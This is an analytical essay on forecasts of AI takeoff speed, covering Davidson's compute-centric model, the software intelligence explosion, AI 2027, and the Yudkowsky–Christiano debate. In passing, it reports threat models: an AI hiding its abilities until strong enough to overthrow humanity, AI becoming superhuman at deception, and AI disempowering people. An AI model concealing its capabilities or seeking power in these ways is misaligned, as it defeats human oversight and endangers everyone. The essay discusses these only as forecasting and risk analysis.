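Within two years, this side result had become a research topic of its own. Whitfill and Wu describe "hot debates" about whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from improving itself through software alone. Daniel Eth and Davidson published a much longer treatment at Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its title uses the new name for what Davidson had called a software-only singularity.

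They argue that the question matters for regulation because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware. Regulators could miss a rapid increase in capability if it came from better software on chips a company already owned.

Eth and Davidson start from AI that can do all the work of AI research, a milestone that doesn't require it to do every other cognitive job. They then hold the amount of hardware fixed and ask whether progress would speed up or fizzle out. The answer depends on a number they call r, which is how many times software doubles in capability for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers now run on software that is twice as good, so they get through the work twice as fast:

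time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month. It includes an r of 1.25, the value for returns to software research in Davidson's 2023 model.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Progress in the first year |
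|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 5 doublings |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 12 doublings |
| 1.25 | 26 days | 23 days | 20 days | no limit after about 8 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 8 days | no limit after about 3 months |

In reality, r would fall as software approached the best that the hardware could run, a limit that the formula leaves out. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this limit lies just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the time a person becomes a productive adult, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶, so there should be plenty of room to train AI more efficiently.

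Progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. With r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times as capable in a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent rate of AI progress from software, hardware and spending combined.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how quickly algorithms improved in the past with how quickly research on them grew. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. They also roughly estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, which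 became about 28 percent more efficient a year while the computing workforce grew by about 7 percent.

These figures mostly measure how much computing power an algorithm saves. They don't fully count new abilities, or improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as letting a model use tools. Eth and Davidson think correcting each omission could double r, and they settle on a range of 1 to 4.

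Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical improvements came while researchers had more computing power every year. Larger computers let researchers run more experiments and use new algorithms that wouldn't have worked on smaller machines. The size of this adjustment is a judgement, and the conclusion depends on it: the first range is almost entirely above 1, the threshold for an explosion, while the second runs from half the threshold to twice it. They put the probability of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent. That is less confident than Davidson's "more likely than not" of 2023, but it assumes no new hardware, and they think an explosion is more likely if chips keep improving.

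Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also consider hardware in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note from the same month. They separate the software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it helps to make more of them.

### Long training runs and slow thinkers

The obstacles Davidson listed in 2023 get a closer look in the 2025 paper. Long training runs could stop an explosion if every generation of AI had to wait months for the next, but developers could use some of their gains in efficiency to make training shorter. A 30-fold improvement, for instance, could pay for a run that is ten times larger in effective terms and takes a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes a fraction k as long as the run before, then even an unlimited number of runs takes only:

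2 months ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.75, the total is 8 months. With k at 0.9, it is 20 months, which could put superintelligence beyond Davidson's one-year limit. Shortening the runs also uses up efficiency that could have gone into better AI, so r has to be high enough to sustain both. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make getting from automated AI research to superhuman AI take up to three times as long.

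Having many copies of an AI may speed up research less than the sample problem suggests. Since 2023, developers have improved AI's answers by letting models think for longer, so the first AI able to do all AI research may need enormous amounts of computing for each task. Eth and Davidson describe an AI that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the delay to be short because the cost of running AI of a given ability has been falling quickly.

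They also argue that an explosion is more likely if AI learns to do AI research soon, while plenty of easy ideas remain. This is in tension with Davidson's earlier warning about AGI that is cheap to train. If AGI arrives early, more ideas will be left to discover, but there might be fewer AIs to discover them.

### AI 2027

Alexander returned to the question in April 2025 in *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The post presents *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

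Alexander wasn't responsible for the numbers. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the main authors, says Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), gives the estimate of how fast AI would improve. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander directs readers to this and the other supplements, which he thinks many people had missed.

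Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, meaning an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as a company's best programmer, but 30 times faster and with many copies running at once. Like Eth and Davidson, they assume no growth in computing power for training. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divide by how much AI would speed up the work, a factor that grows along the way.

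| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

About 118 years of human research therefore fit into 13 months. The lower speed-ups already allow for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast as people but make research as a whole only five times as fast, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

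This forecast is more aggressive than Davidson's because it starts from AI that can code, while his starts from AI that can do every cognitive task. It is also very uncertain. Its 80 percent range is 2.4 to a million years for the 95 years, and June 2027 to some time after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence. For the first step, FutureSearch combined four forecasts into an estimate of 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the forecast's own simulation.

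### Objections and revisions

Lifland told AXRP that the weakest part of the method was the estimate of how long humans would need to build a superintelligence without AI's help. Nobody has watched people try this, so he and Kokotajlo relied mostly on intuition and rough extrapolation. A disclaimer added to the forecast in December 2025 defends using intuition on the grounds that there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

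That month the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its old models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it forecasts less help from AI before then. Lifland explains that the old forecast for a superhuman coder's arrival mistakenly assumed that software would improve twice as fast if AI made researchers twice as productive, although new ideas get harder to find as software improves. The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because its authors estimated separately how long humans would take to complete each stage.

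The replacement handles diminishing returns in a way that Lifland says resembles Davidson's 2023 model. It has two main parameters for an explosion driven by software:

- β is how many orders of magnitude the total stock of research must grow to make software ten times as efficient.
- M is how many orders of magnitude more research AI can do, on the same chips, once software is ten times as efficient.

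Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. Eth and Davidson apply the same condition, but they assume that software twice as good does twice as much research, which makes M equal to 1. Their r is 1 divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is greater than 1.

The new model is more specific about the role of AI's growing skill. Lifland expects a very fast explosion to come mainly from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Even with unlimited coding, a shortage of computing power would soon limit experiments, but better taste gets more out of each one. To estimate M, his group asks AI researchers how much better the best people at their companies are than typical ones, and looks at how quickly AI has gone from ordinary to outstanding human performance in other fields.

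This is still indirect evidence. The post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak and the economic models don't fit the problem well. It tentatively finds that returns may be high enough for an explosion, and recommends experiments to test this. A commenter objects that it would be more useful to study what prevents AI from doing the work now, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty learning on the job. The objection has some merit, because estimates of r describe what happens after AI can do all the research, and can't show how close AI is to that point.

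Lifland had hoped to base later versions of the model on measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, said such measurements had become difficult because nobody wants to give up AI for the comparison.

Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is now about two years, with a 20 percent chance that it takes ten years or more. His median dates are 2035, or perhaps 2034, for AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and 2036 for superintelligence. That gap is close to Davidson's estimate of one year, although Lifland warns against estimating the time between two milestones by subtracting their median dates. He defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. He expects the last step to take quite a while if there is no software intelligence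 explosion.

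## How uncertain the three-year figure is

Davidson's three-year figure is the median of 10,000 runs of the Full Takeoff Model. Takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. Alexander reports the three-year figure but not this range.

### From eight years to three

Davidson reached the figure in stages, and each stage changed the answer by a year or more.

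| Calculation | Length of takeoff | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed | 8 years | starting point, with people doing all the research |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI's help | about 12 years | adds bottlenecks, such as the slow build-up of chips |
| Full Takeoff Model, best-guess scenario | about 5 years | AI speeds up research and economic growth |
| Many runs with varied inputs | about 4 years | the median effective FLOP gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 |
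| The same runs, with AI research possibly easier to automate | about 3 years | AI does more of the research when takeoff begins |

The last two steps come from Davidson's uncertainty about his inputs. The typical gap is narrower than his best guess because AGI takes little compute to train in some runs, and in those runs the gap can't be wide.

The estimate drops by one final year because AI research may be much easier to automate than other work. In runs where it is, AI already does most AI research by the time it can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, so progress is fast from the start of takeoff. The median rises to 4.3 years if takeoff is instead measured from AI that can do 20 percent of research tasks to AI that can do all of them.

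Other ways of measuring takeoff give similar lengths. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results on the model's website, gives a median of 2.4 years for world economic growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. Going from AI that doubles humanity's cognitive output to AI that multiplies it by ten takes 2.1 years. The short takeoff therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice to start measuring at 20 percent automation.

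### How the Monte Carlo analysis works

A Monte Carlo analysis replaces the single best guess for each input with a range. Davidson gave most inputs a conservative value, which makes takeoff slower, and an aggressive value, which makes it faster. In each run, the program picks a random value for each of these inputs, half the time between the conservative value and the best guess, and half the time between the best guess and the aggressive value. The effective FLOP gap ranges from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude with a best guess of 4, so half the initial draws are below 4 and half are above. The program draws the compute needed for AGI from Davidson's adjusted version of Cotra's distribution.

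Davidson linked several of the inputs because drawing each one independently would produce some implausible scenarios. If spending on software research grows fast in a run, spending on chips and hardware research usually does too. If AGI takes a lot of compute, the gap tends to be wider and investment tends to grow more slowly, because it's harder to expand quickly from a high base.

Some draws are still inconsistent with what AI can do now, so the program redraws any inputs that imply AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of hardware and software research. It doesn't redraw the requirement for AGI, because Cotra had already adjusted that to reflect that AGI didn't seem close, and Davidson didn't want to count the same evidence twice.

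This filter became a problem within months, because Davidson's guess of 10 percent for GPT-4 was ten times the maximum it allows. A looser filter would restore some of the wide gaps he had rejected and would probably lengthen takeoff. The filter also nearly rules out in advance the early wake-up that Alexander wondered about. Only about 1 percent of the runs have wake-up before 2024.

Davidson thinks he made the links between inputs too strong, which would make extreme results too common. But the model could also understate extremes, because an input he gave a range can never fall outside it, even if the range is wrong.

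### The range of results

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff in years, main analysis | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Takeoff in years, Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Takeoff in years, lower requirement for AGI | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Date of full automation, main analysis | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Date of full automation, lower requirement | 2027 | 2033.7 | 2054.9 |

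Most of the shortest takeoffs combine a narrow gap with plenty of room to put more of the world's chips into one training run. In other short takeoffs, AI has already automated much of AI research when takeoff begins. The takeoff figures leave out the 11 percent of runs in which AI can't do everything by 2100. Progress is slowest in those runs, so including them would probably raise the upper end of the range.

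Davidson's own beliefs differ from the model's results because he made two adjustments by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also added the 30 percent for delays that the model leaves out. The two adjustments roughly cancel out at the median, which stays at three years, but they widen the range at both ends. The 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th in the model's results and about 67 times the 10th in Davidson's beliefs.

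Lowering the median compute needed for AGI from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹ in the model shortened takeoff by more than a year and made AGI arrive almost ten years sooner.

The published figures don't all agree. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045, probably from a run with slightly different inputs. Davidson's text gives 11 years for the 90th percentile, while his table gives 12.5. Both differences are small compared with the width of the range.

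### Uncertainty about the model itself

The Monte Carlo analysis varies the inputs but not the equations, so its range is too narrow if the equations might be wrong. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares the project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and expects reality to differ substantially from the model.

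One of the reviewer's examples concerns software. In Davidson's model, a better algorithm makes every FLOP more valuable by the same factor, whatever the size of the training run. But when researchers compared transformers, the networks behind the GPT models, with older networks called LSTMs, the transformers' advantage grew with scale. Extending the reviewer's formula, a transformer is worth about 10 times as much compute as an LSTM in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,400 times as much in a run of 10³⁶. Davidson's method would therefore underestimate the improvement by a factor of about 150, and three such improvements would raise the error to a factor of several million. This is a long extrapolation from one comparison, but if it holds, AGI would be much closer, and none of the Monte Carlo runs test that possibility.

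The history of games suggests a slower takeoff. Davidson notes that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, which is hard to reconcile with AI crossing the human range in most paid work within a few years. He suggests that games took longer because older kinds of AI improved more slowly, received less money and didn't help with their own development. He also suggests that only paid players matter for an economic measure, and AI took much less time to get from the weakest of them to the strongest. These points are reasonable, but Davidson doesn't work out how much of the difference they explain, and he calls the subject very important to investigate further.

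Davidson also built a simpler model that treats intelligence as a single scale and gives a takeoff of roughly six months to two years. He trusts it less because AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others.

### Confidence intervals and "vibes"

Alexander raises the question of confidence intervals for the main forecast in the Astral Codex Ten explainer, but doesn't give any. He says the debate over Bio Anchors made him suspect that all forecasts of when AI will arrive are based on "vibes". If a model with many parameters gives a result that looks insane, the forecaster can keep changing the inputs until the result matches what everyone already thinks. Alexander adds that this needn't be deliberate, and that Davidson may simply have a very good model. But he notes that 2043 fits the vibes very well, which in June 2023 were for human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s.

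The suspicion of bias is reasonable, and it came up again in a 2026 argument about social pressure on forecasters. Davidson had plenty of discretion, and his cautious choice to halve the returns to software research moved the model's AGI date by about three years. But bias in the median is separate from the width of the range, and Davidson was much less committed to 2043 than the explainer suggests. Alexander doesn't mention that the model gives about a 10% chance of full automation before mid-2029 and a slightly higher chance that it won't happen by 2100.

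Alexander also compares Davidson's date of 2043 with Cotra's forecasts. Her original median was 2052, so 2043 seemed a sensible correction for a model that adds AI's help with research. But Cotra had since moved her forecast to 2040, partly because Davidson's work persuaded her and partly for other reasons. This left Davidson's date later than the forecast his model was meant to bring forward. Alexander concludes that somebody needs to update, and jokes that Davidson should find a new consideration that brings AGI to the mid-2030s, which would also fit the vibes.

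Someone who accepts Davidson's account of how AI speeds up research but thinks AGI is easier to train can get a much earlier date from the same model. His run with the lower training requirement gives a median of 2033.7.

Alexander is less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because, he says, there were no existing vibes about takeoff speeds, and the result sounds crazy, which he takes as a good sign that nobody rigged it. This is weak evidence, since people had been arguing about takeoff for years, as he describes later in the same post, and a mistake can produce a strange result as easily as an honest calculation can. Davidson, by contrast, calls his own probabilities "not robust" in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and says he will probably look back on them as unreasonable even given what he knew when he wrote.

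### How others presented the range

In the same January post, Davidson gives a set of probabilities before any discussion of the results.

| Length of takeoff | Main forecast | If AGI takes about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10 percent | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| Under 3 years | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| Under 10 years | 80 percent | 90 percent |

He then argues at similar length for a takeoff of less than a year and for one of more than five years, which he gives a probability of about 40 percent. A reader of this post would see three years as the middle of a wide range.

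The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* present the range even more simply:

| Case | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Orders of magnitude a year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | about 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | about 16 years |

These three divisions need no economics, and would have fitted easily into the explainer.

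The Rational Animations video shows that a popular account can include the uncertainty. In the script, Liu and Writer (a pseudonym) explain in a few sentences how a Monte Carlo analysis works. They give the medians of 2043 and three years, immediately add that these are only the middle of a very broad range, and then give the 10 percent chances at each end. These are the model's results without Davidson's adjustments, so the range is still narrower than the one he believed in.

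In their video, Liu and Writer are less careful, saying it's very hard to find realistic inputs that don't lead to AI capable of any cognitive task by around 2060. But a fifth of the model's runs reach full automation after 2070 or not at all by 2100, and Davidson drew the inputs for those runs from ranges he considered plausible. Davidson himself made the weaker claim that his probability of AGI by 2060 had risen.

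### Averages, medians and the charts

Davidson's three-year figure is a median, although Alexander says that Davidson averages all the simulations to get a "mainline world". The average is 5.1 years because a few very long takeoffs pull it up.

No single run corresponds to the medians, because Davidson calculates each one separately. The median date at which AI can do 20 percent of tasks is 2038.3 and the median date at which it can do all of them is 2043.3. These are five years apart, although the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Three invented runs show how this can happen:

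| Run | AI can do 20 percent | AI can do 100 percent | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2043 | 15 years |
| B | 2038 | 2040 | 2 years |
| C | 2050 | 2053 | 3 years |
| Median of each column | 2038 | 2043 | 3 years |

The video makes a mistake of this kind when it subtracts three years from 2043 and puts 20 percent automation in 2040.

Alexander illustrates what he calls Davidson's "median scenario" with two charts, one of the inputs to computing power and one of the size of the largest training run each year. The charts almost certainly show the best-guess scenario. Davidson's page has curves like these for that scenario, while the Monte Carlo analysis doesn't produce a single set of curves. The explainer's wake-up date of about 2034 also fits the best-guess inputs better than the Monte Carlo median of 2036.6.

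The explainer takes its three-year figure from one calculation and its charts from another, in which takeoff lasts about five years. Readers are unlikely to notice, because the two calculations give almost the same date for AGI (2043 and 2044).

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson and Epoch tested which inputs matter most by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Davidson's ranking of inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff includes three that Alexander barely mentions or leaves out.

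| Rank | Input | In the explainer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed to train AGI | yes |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | yes |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | yes |
| 4 | Returns to software research | only within the sample problem |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | no |
| 6 | How much the tasks AI can't do hold back research | yes |
| 7 | How far extra thinking time can replace training | no |

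Alexander chose well, given how little space he had. He also discusses the growth of investment, which isn't in the top seven. Because he leaves out the fifth input, his readers can't see why the median is three years instead of four.

The seventh input matters more for the date. An AI can often do better if it has longer to think, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to each maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought this kind of trade-off could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, or possibly even smaller. Including it brings AGI about five years closer in the best-guess scenario. The reviewer saw a version with the trade-off switched off and urged Davidson to switch it on because the results were so sensitive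 to it.

Epoch AI calls the sensitivity analysis behind the ranking "superficial." Its main weakness is that an input's importance can depend on the values of the others. Being able to put more chips into one training run, for instance, shortens takeoff much more if the gap is narrow. The reviewer suggested measuring each input's effect across many settings of the others, and testing pairs of inputs together.

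Alexander's experiments in the playground have the same weakness, since he changed only one or two values at a time. Most changes moved the dates without stopping the acceleration. His test for taking a result seriously is whether it stays steady across a wide range of plausible changes. By that test, his experiments support the claim that AI will speed up its own development, but not the three-year figure, because the length of takeoff varies more than tenfold across Davidson's plausible inputs.

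Combined changes may also explain the effect of the "conservative" preset, which puzzled Alexander because none of the big, obvious inputs seemed responsible. Small reductions compound when a model multiplies its inputs. Lowering five factors by 20 percent each cuts their product to about a third of its original value, though changing any one of them back would make little difference. The preset's 27-year takeoff is close to the 99th percentile of the Monte Carlo analysis (28 years). Without the percentiles, neither Alexander nor his readers could tell how unlikely Davidson thought such a slow takeoff was.

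## How the post recast the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Every run of the Full Takeoff Model assumes that AI improves continuously as computing power and research grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that it might not. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, as the steam engine and the railway did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the main defender of gradual progress with his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". He and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2021, and Alexander explained their debate in April 2022 in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander returned to the subject in the June 2023 explainer, this time with Davidson's numbers.

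### Christiano's test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than people are used to.

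| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 3 percent |
| 8 years | 9 percent |
| 4 years | 19 percent |
| 2 years | 41 percent |
| 1 year | 100 percent |

Christiano reasons that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly worse one earlier, and that the worse one would still have been valuable. He therefore expects companies to sell weaker versions of AI, and the economy to grow faster, before the strongest version exists. Similarly, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

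### Yudkowsky's case for sudden leaps

Some of Yudkowsky's arguments are compatible with smooth underlying progress. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the AI has improved at the same rate.

The economy may also not reflect what AI can do, in which case growth would look ordinary until the disaster. This could happen if regulators keep useful systems off the market for years. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. It could also happen if an AI that wanted to overthrow humanity hid its abilities until it was strong enough, as it would have reason to do.

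In his other arguments, Yudkowsky denies that progress is smooth. Nobody built a slightly worse atomic bomb a few years before the first real one, and the Wright brothers didn't succeed by enlarging a plane that couldn't fly. Somebody might discover how to make machines truly intelligent just as suddenly. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it releases 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has about 0.005 percent as many neutrons as it started with, and the second has 22,000 times as many.

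The comparison shows that a tiny difference in the cause can make an enormous difference to the result, but not that the difference appears quickly. After ten generations the two reactions are still only about 2 percent apart. They separate so fast in a bomb because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas new generations of AI have taken months. Alexander found the metaphor confusing in 2022 because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons.

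### How Alexander judged the debate in 2022

In the 2022 post, Alexander mostly sides with Christiano. He thinks, for example, that AI could do two thirds of AI research without being able to do all of it, because in some laboratories interns probably do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. If so, AI's contribution can grow gradually. Yudkowsky has to assume that improvements in AI hardly help for a long time and then superintelligence arrives, and Alexander sees no particular evidence for that.

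Alexander was less impressed by the debate itself, in which Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of their time trying to find where they disagreed. Both expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to end with everybody suddenly dying, so their predictions for the years before that are nearly the same. They eventually found one thing to bet on, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did.

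Alexander's verdict is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He bases it on two small measurements of opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people gave Christiano's prediction a 69 percent chance, about four percentage points less than before the debate. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander calls the two results similar. Both moved toward Yudkowsky, but only the Metaculus figure supports "Paul absolutely", because a median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale.

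The post also presented a slow takeoff as one that would give people time to respond. They would see that something terrifying was happening before it became apocalyptic, and they could test weaker AIs and bring in governments. In a fast takeoff, researchers would need to have safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error.

Alexander ended the post with a comment by Raemon, who argued that Christiano's world might be the more frightening one. Raemon said the situation could change several times while people were still carrying out their plans, and dull, badly controlled AI systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence existed. So readers had already seen the idea that gradual progress could be dangerous, but only in someone else's comment at the end of a long post.

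### What changed in June 2023

In the explainer, Alexander puts that warning first and withdraws the term "slow takeoff". He also gives a length of time instead of calling takeoff slow or fast. His readers mainly learn that the old dispute involved two separate questions, how smoothly AI improves and how quickly it improves, as Davidson had argued in a May post called "Continuous doesn't mean slow".

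In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress is perfectly continuous, and a 60 percent chance that it lasts less than five. He thinks the effective compute in the largest training run will probably grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold. Closing his best-guess gap of 10,000 times would take two years at a hundredfold a year and almost six at fivefold.

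Takeoff speed is easier to argue about in years than with labels like "fast" and "slow", but only if everyone is measuring the same period. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson chose an earlier period because he thinks the more important disagreement is about how long AI will have a huge impact before it reaches human level. Christiano's test is based on the economy and doesn't start or end at a fixed level of AI.

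In 2022 Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point. Davidson's estimate of three years, with up to one more to reach superintelligence, could almost fit in that range, so the two men disagree more clearly about whether progress will leap than about how long it will take.

Alexander kept some of the old vocabulary. He stopped calling Davidson's forecast "slow", but in the explainer he still uses "fast takeoff" to mean one with a sudden leap. In his next post on the subject, he refers to "MIRI and other fast takeoff proponents", although Davidson is one too by any ordinary meaning of "fast".

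### Is a slow takeoff ahead of a fast one?

Alexander also says that a slow takeoff will "necessarily" be faster than a fast one. He draws one curve for gradual progress and another for progress with a leap, and points out that the gradual curve would be higher at every point if the two were superimposed. Christiano had similarly argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner.

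Yudkowsky had already objected that this treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed date. Suppose gradual progress would lead to full automation in 2043, but in another world someone discovers a technique in 2030 that achieves it at once. The gradual world is ahead until 2030 and behind for the next thirteen years. The date of the leap determines which curve is higher, and Alexander chose that date when he drew the chart.

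He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he asks whether the result is just an artefact of where he put the cliff. He says his broader point is that if a leap lies somewhere along the path, people will reach it sooner with AI's help. That is true if the leap requires a certain amount of earlier progress. But this compares research with and without AI's help, and AI could also help before a leap.

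Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI holds only if AGI is equally hard to train in both cases. When he made AGI easier to train in his model, takeoff got shorter and AGI came sooner. Someone who becomes convinced of a fast takeoff may therefore have a reason to expect AGI sooner, whereas Alexander's "necessarily" suggests that it must come later.

### The two schools

Alexander presents Davidson's work as Open Philanthropy's side of a long conflict between two groups of futurists. The Open Philanthropy school expects AI's rise to be gradual, involve many powerful actors, and perhaps be survivable, while the MIRI school expects it to be sudden, involve only one powerful actor, and end in catastrophe.

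The post's framing is a useful guide to who talks to whom, but it combines three predictions that needn't go together. Davidson forecasts only the first, and his simulation doesn't show that a gradual takeoff would be survivable. He acknowledges that the model can't directly predict when AI will understand its own situation, when it will be superhuman at deception, or when it will kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

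Davidson also places himself between the two men. He describes one of his main conclusions as a reply to Christiano, who he thinks is right that takeoff will probably be continuous but who also expected it to be slow. He suggests that the report can also be seen as a version of Yudkowsky's 2013 essay "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" with numbers in it. Yudkowsky argued there that AGI would lead to accelerating growth, and Davidson adds data on what research spending buys and on how AI improves with computing power. He points out that Yudkowsky doesn't argue in the essay for a takeoff of weeks rather than years, so Davidson's forecast doesn't contradict it.

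The explainer mentions neither connection. Its readers see Davidson as an Open Philanthropy researcher defending Open Philanthropy's position, when much of what he says is a warning to people who already agree with Christiano.

### Davidson on Christiano's own test

The test that Christiano proposed shows more clearly how far Davidson has moved from him. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson restates it as the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 2 or less slow and one of 4 or more fast.

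For comparison, the ratios are all below 2 for the five doublings since 1913 and between about 2 and 3 for the four doublings between 1100 and 1913. The research group AI Impacts found that the ratio may have been above 4 around the time people took up farming.

Davidson's best guess is that AI will produce a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and that later ones will be slightly below 2. That is on or near the border of a fast takeoff. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent, which would be like jumping from an eight-year doubling to one that takes less than a year. But he considers it plausible that all the ratios will be below 2, as Christiano expected.

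The simulation gives a similar answer. These are the median doubling times for world output in the years before AI can do every cognitive task:

| Years before full automation | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

If a smooth curve joins these figures, world output rises by roughly 80 to 90 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. Christiano's test requires 100 percent, so the curve narrowly fails it. This is only a rough check, because the figures are separate medians rather than results from a single run. Davidson also thinks the growth rates are too high, since the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

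The time available to respond may be shorter than the takeoff. In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson says AI probably won't be able to give clear warnings of danger until some time after it can do 20 percent of tasks, and could probably kill everyone before it can do 100 percent. He expects AI to need to be able to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 percent, before it could disempower humanity. Alexander jokes that journalists will at least have time to publish a few articles calling the fears overblown. He doesn't mention that the three-year takeoff includes some time before the first warning and some after it is too late to respond.

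### Chimps and humans

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for leaps in AI ability is human evolution. As Alexander explained in 2022, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimps and from chimps to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step made little difference, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Developers might likewise enlarge their AI models several times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get an AI that can take over the world.

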